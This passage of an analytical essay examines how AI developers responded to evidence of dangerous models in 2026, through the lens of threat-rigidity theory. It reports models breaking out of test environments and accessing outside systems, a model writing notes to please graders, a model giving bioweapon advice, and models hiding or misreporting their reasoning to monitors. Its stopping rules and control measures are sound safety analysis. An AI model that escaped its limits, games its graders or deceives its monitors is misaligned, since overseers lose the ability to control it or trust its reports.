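Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may well be right, but the timing raises the same doubt as OpenAI's decision to revise its framework while Astra was approaching a limit.

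### A model for selected organizations

The evidence was stronger in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview proved much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own systems in a programme called Project Glasswing. By May, the programme had identified 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them serious or critical, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

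Outsiders had trouble checking how dangerous the model was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. Khlaaf thought withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while keeping experts from testing its claims. A later review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supported both sides. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

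Tech Jack Solutions also reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public until much stronger defences existed. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking.

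Two months may have been long enough to build filters on the model, but it was very little time to make the world's software harder to attack. Because "defences" could have meant either, the condition was difficult to break, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been met or relaxed.

Anthropic's leaders apparently restricted Mythos Preview on their own judgement, not because a written threshold required it. The table of dangerous abilities in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. OpenAI, by contrast, slowed Astra under a rule about hacking. Anthropic's decision counts against the idea that a developer's dominant response is always to release. But if no rule required the restriction, the leaders could also lift it on their own judgement.

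### What became of the promise to pause

The original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, also reads the old policy as a commitment to pause.

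Anthropic replaced its previous Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before it restricted Mythos Preview. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its promises to delay AI development now depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
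|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
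| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider pausing" |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

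Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and a careless competitor is a few weeks behind. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, nor does the second, because the competitor's safeguards are poor. Anthropic then has to consider a pause seriously, but it is not required to pause. This situation worried Anthropic most when it rewrote the policy. It argued that if a careful developer stopped and others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

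Doubt about Opus 4 was enough to require stronger safeguards. Under the new policy, however, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack such evidence.

Anthropic (2026) also cited its experience with the old rules. It said its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so staff could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The company also thought that one developer might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that openly revising the rules was more honest.

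These are serious arguments, and Anthropic published them along with a list of changes. But every developer can say that stopping alone would only help its rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. The texts support the narrower conclusion that pausing, once required, became optional except in two situations that may never arise.

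Staw and his co-authors expected threatened organizations to make their procedures more formal. Anthropic made its procedures less formal, describing fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". But a rule written in advance can protect people from their own reactions under pressure, so a company that drops one may fall back on habit more easily later.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, normally approve each published risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. If they rely heavily on the claim that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

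In July 2026, Anthropic made a smaller change that comes closer to what the theory predicts about information. It had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who held ordinary clearance. It now shares them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some details. The restriction does not seem panicked, because Anthropic announced it in a routine revision and 200 people can still raise many objections. The company has lost little if this group includes the safety researchers most likely to object, but the policy does not explain how Anthropic chooses its members.

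### Intrusions that Anthropic had not noticed

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Nine days later, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A configuration error had left an outside organization's test environment connected to the internet when it was supposed to be cut off. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests.

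Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fairly candid explanation. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they may have interpreted signs that the systems around them were real in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. They were also willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. Anthropic had relied on the set-up of the environment as its only layer of protection and had mostly reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Its largest blind spot was tests run by other organizations.

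Anthropic had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, but it was not watching closely when outsiders tested its models' hacking. It learned of the problem because a competitor had admitted to a similar one. Public disclosure spread the warning within days, whereas in 1978 nobody had been responsible for passing Bert Dunn's warning from one nuclear plant to another.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meanwhile, staff built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August, most of the work had resumed, though some high-risk training tasks were still on hold.

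The company's actions that spring are better evidence against rigidity, because no public scandal had forced them. In February, staff discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to please whoever might be grading it. By April, teams were creating training tasks faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic froze changes to those tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and sent more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

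Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped work on most new features, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Nobody has published similar conditions for ending OpenAI's August pause. The company changed both its resources and its routines, which most of the newspapers Gilbert studied did not do.

Under the new routines, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had made a similar mistake when they blamed their detectors.

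To find out how much such tasks matter, researchers trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the ordinary Claude models behaved as badly in the same hacking simulations. The result strengthens the case that Anthropic's own training contributed to the intrusions, and a company trying to restrict information would be unlikely to have run the experiment and published it.

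The company was less clear about who was to blame. It wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security", but also that its internal security had not contributed to them. Both statements can be true, because the open connection was in someone else's environment. This mixed account makes it hard to tell which branch of threat-rigidity theory applies.

### A resignation and a colleague who agreed

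MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

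Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic's efforts, so he did not fully accept the charge that the company was acting irresponsibly.

When a departing employee publicly attacked Anthropic, a senior researcher agreed with much of the criticism under his own name. In late November, Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead. This runs against the usual reading of threat-rigidity theory, which predicts that staff will unite behind their leaders, especially in response to an attack like this.

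His reply fits the part of the 1981 article's theory that predicts open dissent when people blame a danger on their own organization's failings. He described the danger as a problem that Anthropic was helping to create and did not know how to solve, not as something that rivals or regulators had imposed on it.

The fit is only partial because the same branch also predicts that leaders will lose control, and there is no sign that they did. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer kept their authority over major decisions. Anthropic may also have tolerated such arguments long before anyone felt threatened, in which case Hubinger's reply reflects its ordinary culture rather than a response to pressure.

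The reply also did not do the company much harm. Anthropic had long told the public that AI was dangerous, and its leaders wanted the industry to slow down. Later that month, its chief executive made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement in AI's abilities (Amodei, 2026). The company would face a much harder test if a safety lead publicly opposed a particular launch the week before it happened. Coxon did oppose the company's whole course, but he was leaving when he did so.

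### A delay without an accident

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it uses a great deal of computing power. Amodei (2026) described the delay and other steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, and also proposed legislation.

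*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main aims of the pause were to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he did not say who had argued for or against it.

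This fits performance-feedback theory, except that the company's leaders created the shortfall themselves by raising the target.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated the delay as a postponed public release, but the passages he quotes describe two further decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The internal limit is perhaps the most telling of these decisions, because no customer would have noticed if staff had used the model freely.

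Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

The timing could raise doubts about Anthropic's motives. Its shares had begun trading that month, a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the announcement, with Coxon among the speakers. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened afterwards. Pressure from critics may explain why Amodei described the delay so prominently, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay itself, which set the company back six weeks when its competitors are rarely more than a few months behind.

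Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. If the company starts in January as planned and publishes what improved, outsiders can judge whether the standard affected its decision.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

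The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

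Neither company contradicted this in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company had already delayed pretraining and might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news investigation, but the two companies have thousands of employees. Some of the sources may also be people outside the companies. Worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and colleagues who have heard the same alarming story can sound like independent witnesses. The article also combines Anthropic and OpenAI in many of its claims, so a reader cannot tell whether the executives who seemed out of touch worked at one company or both. Because the sources are unnamed, nobody can ask them what they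 saw firsthand.

Still, people have made some of the same points on the record. Hubinger had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The general worries therefore depend little on anonymous sources, but the details about particular models come almost entirely from them.

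The complaint about executives would support threat-rigidity theory if it meant that bad news had stopped reaching them. At Anthropic, that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays, which discuss many of the same dangers. Employees may instead have meant that their leaders knew the facts but were not worried enough, a disagreement that more information would not settle.

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safer

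Some of the people Mills interviewed were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. This would remove one large danger, that criminals could ask the models for help, and the companies would not have to rely on filters that millions of users might try to get around.

Other dangers would remain. Someone could still steal the weights, and a model can do harm without being released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use only, and the Claude intrusions happened during tests. A developer would also be free to use the model to build a stronger one. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for such research during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate,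 and Amodei himself has suggested a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

Secrecy would also exclude many of the people who find faults. Khlaaf's objection to the handling of Mythos Preview would be stronger against a model that no outsider could use. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, the organizations in Project Glasswing could not have used it to repair their software.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses a much greater risk of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a model whose main danger was hacking might not qualify. Amodei has given outside evaluators, including METR, what he calls "employee-like access" to the company's models. If that access includes internal models and the evaluators can publish their findings,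 a model withheld from the public could still receive outside scrutiny. Otherwise, outsiders may first learn of a dangerous model the way Hugging Face did.

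## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what little is known

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about their own failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less, but that alone doesn't show that they have had fewer failures or that they are hiding them.

### Why open companies can look worse

Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. The first monitors its models closely, notices 15 of the incidents and publishes 12. The second notices four and publishes one. Anyone who counts published incidents will think the first developer is 12 times as dangerous, although both had the same number and the first knows far more about its own.

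Publicly known incidents are not a fair sample of those that occur, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it. Anthropic learned of its models' intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and a developer that has never looked can honestly say that it knows of none.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, acknowledges that the graders struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. The graders also have to assume that official reports are true. Out of a maximum of 4.3, they gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. A count of incidents favours secretive companies, but these scores are biased against them, since a secretive company loses marks even if its private practice is good.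 The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before any of the summer's intrusions became public.

Outside testers could fill some of the gaps, but they depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers get only days with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

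### Google DeepMind's late report and stricter vetting

In spring 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals.

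Commercial secrecy explains much of this, but some of the blocked papers may have mattered for safety. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped papers that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors' models, and some that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, because it did not want to seem hostile. Unlike the American nuclear companies, Google competes with the companies it would be warning. The company replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics, which can be true even if it blocks some papers.

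The extra approvals and embargoes resemble constriction of control and restriction of information, but the scientists described limits on what left the company, and people inside may have read the blocked papers freely. Nobody has linked the new rules to a dangerous test result, and if there was a threat, it came from competitors.

The same spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish this kind of information. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found a week later that no card had appeared. Google had published one by May. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company publishes one detailed technical report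 for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to Fortune (2025). The delay had drawn criticism by then, and British lawmakers later accused Google of a "breach of trust".

Google's policy is coherent, but outsiders see the detailed evidence only after they can no longer influence the release. Google may have tested thoroughly and been slow to write up the results, or it may have released the model before it finished checking it. Google's first model card was not unusually brief, since Meta's card for Llama 4 was about the same length.

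A body called the Launch Review forum approves DeepMind's model releases, according to Google (2026). In 2026, the Future of Life Institute could not work out which group, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google's framework relies on critical capability levels, at which a model might do severe harm without extra safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, and Google said that its safeguards remained active. This discloses a test result but not what anyone did about it. The launch reviewers may have demanded changes or decided that the existing safeguards were enough.

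Google offers a better example of evidence changing practice. It examined a million tasks that coding agents had carried out in its own work, and used the findings to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, an agent it offers to customers. Most of the problems involved agents that had misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too aggressively, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Google described this work in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so it acted without the pressure of a scandal of that kind. Adding a monitor is easier, though, than postponing a product.

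The one claim that control has become more centralized comes from an engineer, who told Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters, and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The article ties the change to trouble releasing models on time. Even if the engineer is right, Google may have centralized control in response to a commercial threat, which is almost no evidence of how it responds to a dangerous model.

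### Meta's intrusion and the Muse launch

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a hacking test. Irregular, the independent company running the test, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Meta issued its statement after The Information reported the intrusion earlier that day, according to CTV News.

Meta did not name the model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026). The Information's sources identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, and one said the model had changed the victim's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), but does not appear to have published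 one by early December.

Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, including when Meta had detected the intrusion, whether anyone had watched the test in real time, who could approve running a model with weaker safeguards, and whether a Meta model had done this before. The answer to the first question matters most for threat-rigidity theory. Meta was restricting information if it had known for weeks and spoke only when reporters called, but it was reasonably prompt if it had learned of the intrusion that week.

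More is known about Muse, the consumer agent Meta launched in September. Each user's agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to keep it away from Meta's systems and other users. In late August, engineers found several ways for an agent to get out, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which draws on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta. The problem reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

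Three executives wrote in an internal post that the work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta launched Muse less than two weeks after that date, so the work probably continued after the launch.

The anonymous source went further, saying they felt that managers wanted fixes that would not delay the launch. The source called the results "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. It is unclear from the executives' post whether anyone proposed a delay. Koebler also notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual.

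The documented part resembles what Clark Gilbert found at newspapers. Faced with a threat, the company very quickly assigned people to the problem but kept the launch date. If the engineers had fixed the worst flaws by then, keeping the date was reasonable.

Employees kept finding faults afterwards. In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. One man was chatting with his agent about fishing weather when it told him the balances of two bank accounts that were not his. Muse reminded a woman to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly given it access to.

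A Meta spokesperson called these "isolated incidents" and said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real, but it reproduced the Signal problem on an Android phone and an Apple laptop with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute. On Android, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications, which one employee said was on by default. A default setting could affect many people, so that fault does not seem isolated.

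Staff got a fuller explanation than the public did. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in instructions push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. This is fairly good evidence that people who worked on Muse were sharing bad news about it, and that somebody was looking for the cause. It does not show whether senior managers read the posts. The difference between the internal and public explanations also fits the distinction that George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew between display and practice.

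Meta has published reports on the testing and governance behind its Muse Spark models. According to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, Meta's first assessment found elevated chemical and biological risks, and the company added safeguards and checked them before release. The test result seems to have changed what Meta did before this launch.

The best-known accusation that Meta hides bad news concerns virtual reality rather than frontier models. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied it and said that it had approved many studies of young people's safety. Sattizahn and Savage spoke from direct experience, and their testimony might be evidence of how Meta's managers treat unwelcome research in general, though managers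 in another division could behave differently.

The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticize a former employer.

### xAI's repairs and its former staff

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has mostly had to respond to embarrassments that users found first. In February 2025, users of its chatbot Grok noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the instruction at once, and because it had left Grok's instructions open for anyone to read, Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should", as Fortune (2025) reported.

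On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's written replies there. Four days later it apologized and blamed a change in the code around the model, which it said had made Grok likely to echo users' extremist posts for about 16 hours. It said it had removed that code, and it published Grok's new instructions.

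The explanation was quick and specific. It accounts for why the posts began when they did, but outsiders can learn little from it about why nobody caught the fault before users saw it. Meanwhile, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Releasing on schedule during a scandal could be a dominant response, but the faulty code was not part of the model, so xAI's managers may have seen no connection between the fault and the launch.

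In early 2026, people used Grok on a large scale to make sexualized pictures of real women and of children. xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026), which is suing xAI on behalf of victims, alleges that the company did this instead of disabling the feature, and that it advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries had become involved, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

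Former staff have been much harsher about the company's safety work. Futurism's *Safety Last* recounts that after a wave of departures in early 2026, one told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Another said the company had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a kind of censorship. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganization to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

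Devin Kim, who led research tooling for Grok, made his accusations under his own name in a lawsuit filed in June 2026. He says he repeatedly warned his superiors about Grok's risks, including that it could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says he was due to present safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025, but co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him first. Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety testing required in the European Union, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). No court has tested these claims. The American Bazaar notes that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial interest in the case.

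If Kim is right, this is a clear case of restricted information, because a manager removed the person carrying the information just before it reached top leadership. Ba also led safety work at xAI, according to Fortune (2026).

But Kim and the anonymous former employee disagree about Musk. Kim's lawyers say that Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law and set up safety processes. In that account, Musk did not get the warning. The former employee blames Musk himself for loosening the model. If that is right, more warnings would have made little difference, and the theory would not apply, because a leader who sees safeguards as censorship is following a preference rather than reverting to habit under threat.

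xAI could have answered some of this, but in 2026 it did not complete the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the index began. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### How far the five questions can be answered

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence arrived, and who received it? | Test results and agent records; unclear which leaders saw them | Muse's flaws reached Zuckerberg; little is known about the August intrusion | Public scandals; internal warnings only by Kim's account |
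| Did leaders see a threat, to what, and from where? | Unknown, apart from reports of commercial pressure | Executives took Muse's flaws seriously; unclear whether they also feared a delay | Unknown |
| Where did decisions move? | Towards headquarters, says one engineer; Google disputes it | Muse's flaws went up to Zuckerberg; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Did information flow less or more? | Less research left the company, by anonymous accounts; unknown inside it | Staff shared Muse's faults internally; the public heard less | Less, if Kim is right |
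| Did resources, routines or neither change? | Google added a monitor; effect on releases unknown | Security staff moved to Muse; the launch went ahead | xAI changed instructions, code and access; otherwise unknown |

More is known about Meta than about Google DeepMind or xAI, largely because Meta employees showed internal posts to reporters. Leaks have their own selection bias, since people seldom leak a post saying that a manager heeded a warning and postponed a launch.

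## Measures inside the company: stopping rules, independent authority and protected dissent

Leaks to reporters, like those about Meta's Muse agent, usually come too late to change a decision. A warning is more useful if the company already has a way to get it to someone who can act on it.

Threat-rigidity theory suggests that a company should prepare for three reactions to a threat. People may carry on out of habit, which a stopping rule written in advance can help prevent. Control may become concentrated in a few people, which a committee, auditor or engineer with independent authority can limit. Information may also be restricted, which the company can limit by protecting people who bring bad news.

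Experts support nearly all measures of this kind. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 specialists about 50 safety practices. On average, 85% agreed with each one, and respondents from AI companies were more supportive than academics. But it was easier to agree in 2023, when few of these practices had yet delayed a valuable model.

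### When a small chance of harm is enough

Suppose that halting a test costs C and the feared harm would cost L. If the probability of that harm is p, and a halt would prevent it, carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Halting is the cheaper choice whenever

p > C / L

In an invented example, a two-day halt costs $200,000 in idle computers and lost time, and an attack on another company would do $50 million of damage. The ratio of the halt's cost to the damage (C/L) is 0.4%, so staff should stop the test if they think the chance of an attack is above one in 250.

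Suppose a monitor raises an ambiguous alert during a test. Assume that agents break out of their limits in one test in 1,000 and, unless stopped, go on to attack somebody. The monitor catches 90% of these breakouts but also raises an alert in 5% of harmless tests. A million tests would produce 900 genuine alerts and 49,950 false ones, so the chance that this alert is genuine is about 1.8%. An engineer would be right to say that the alert is almost certainly false, but should still stop the test, because 1.8% is more than four times the threshold. Even if only one breakout in four led to an attack, the chance of an attack would be 0.44%, still just high enough to justify stopping.

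Stopping for each of 1,000 such alerts would cost $200 million and prevent about $885 million of damage, but staff would find nothing wrong in about 982 cases. People who follow the rule correctly will therefore look overcautious nearly every time, which is a good reason to agree on the rule before anybody has to defend a particular halt.

The company may also be using a smaller L than everybody else. If only $5 million of the damage would fall on the company itself, its private threshold is 4%, and the same alert no longer justifies stopping. This can happen even if nobody is callous, because a halt delays the team's own work this week, while most of the harm would fall on strangers.

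Staff can often reduce the cost of pausing (C) instead of arguing about the probability of harm (p). If a half-hour pause to read the agents' messages costs $5,000, the threshold for pausing drops to 0.01%, and almost any unexplained alert justifies the pause. This reasoning supports OpenAI's new 30-minute rule.

The formula is much less useful when L is very large. If the harm is human extinction, nearly any probability exceeds C/L, so a company that applied the formula literally would never train anything. Estimates of p are also uncertain enough that a manager who wants to continue can argue for 0.3% instead of 1%. A practical rule is therefore based on observable events, such as agents communicating without permission, and only the people who draft the rule need to do the arithmetic.

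### Who has to prove what

If the people who want to stop must show that harm is more likely than not, the alert in the example falls short of that standard by a factor of 28, and almost no early warning would meet it. Thiokol's engineers faced roughly this burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch.

Suppose instead that the people who want to continue must show that the probability is below 0.4%. One of them spends an hour checking the agents' messages, with a method that would miss one genuine case in ten and clear 95% of harmless tests. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.19% and the test can resume. If a reasonably good check exists, putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue need not paralyse a company, since it mostly requires someone to do the check.

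*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this idea to all development of advanced AI. Regulators would set a limit on the probability of each kind of catastrophe, and developers would have to show that their risk was below it. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI systems escaping human control. The paper compares this with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

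Testing alone could hardly meet such a standard. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, all of them realistic enough to count. Wasil and colleagues want evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well, though they conceded in 2024 that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that would strengthen such a case much. A developer could fairly object that this amounts to a ban for now, but would then also be conceding that nobody can show the model to be safe.

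### Rules that their authors can rewrite

A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate have strong reasons to conclude that they are. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that these decision-makers may comply only superficially with their own framework.

Developers can also change their own stopping rules. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a written rule, which is the best evidence that such rules can work at an AI developer. But the rule did not specify what would allow the company to go ahead again. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because the company intended to add them before any model got there. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. According to Not For Private Gain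 (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the company still had not updated the framework, so it was improvising the safeguards while the model was on hold.

The coalition also compared the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and Europe. The newer document leaves out the commitment to stop development at the Critical level, yet it is the one OpenAI risks legal penalties in California for breaking.

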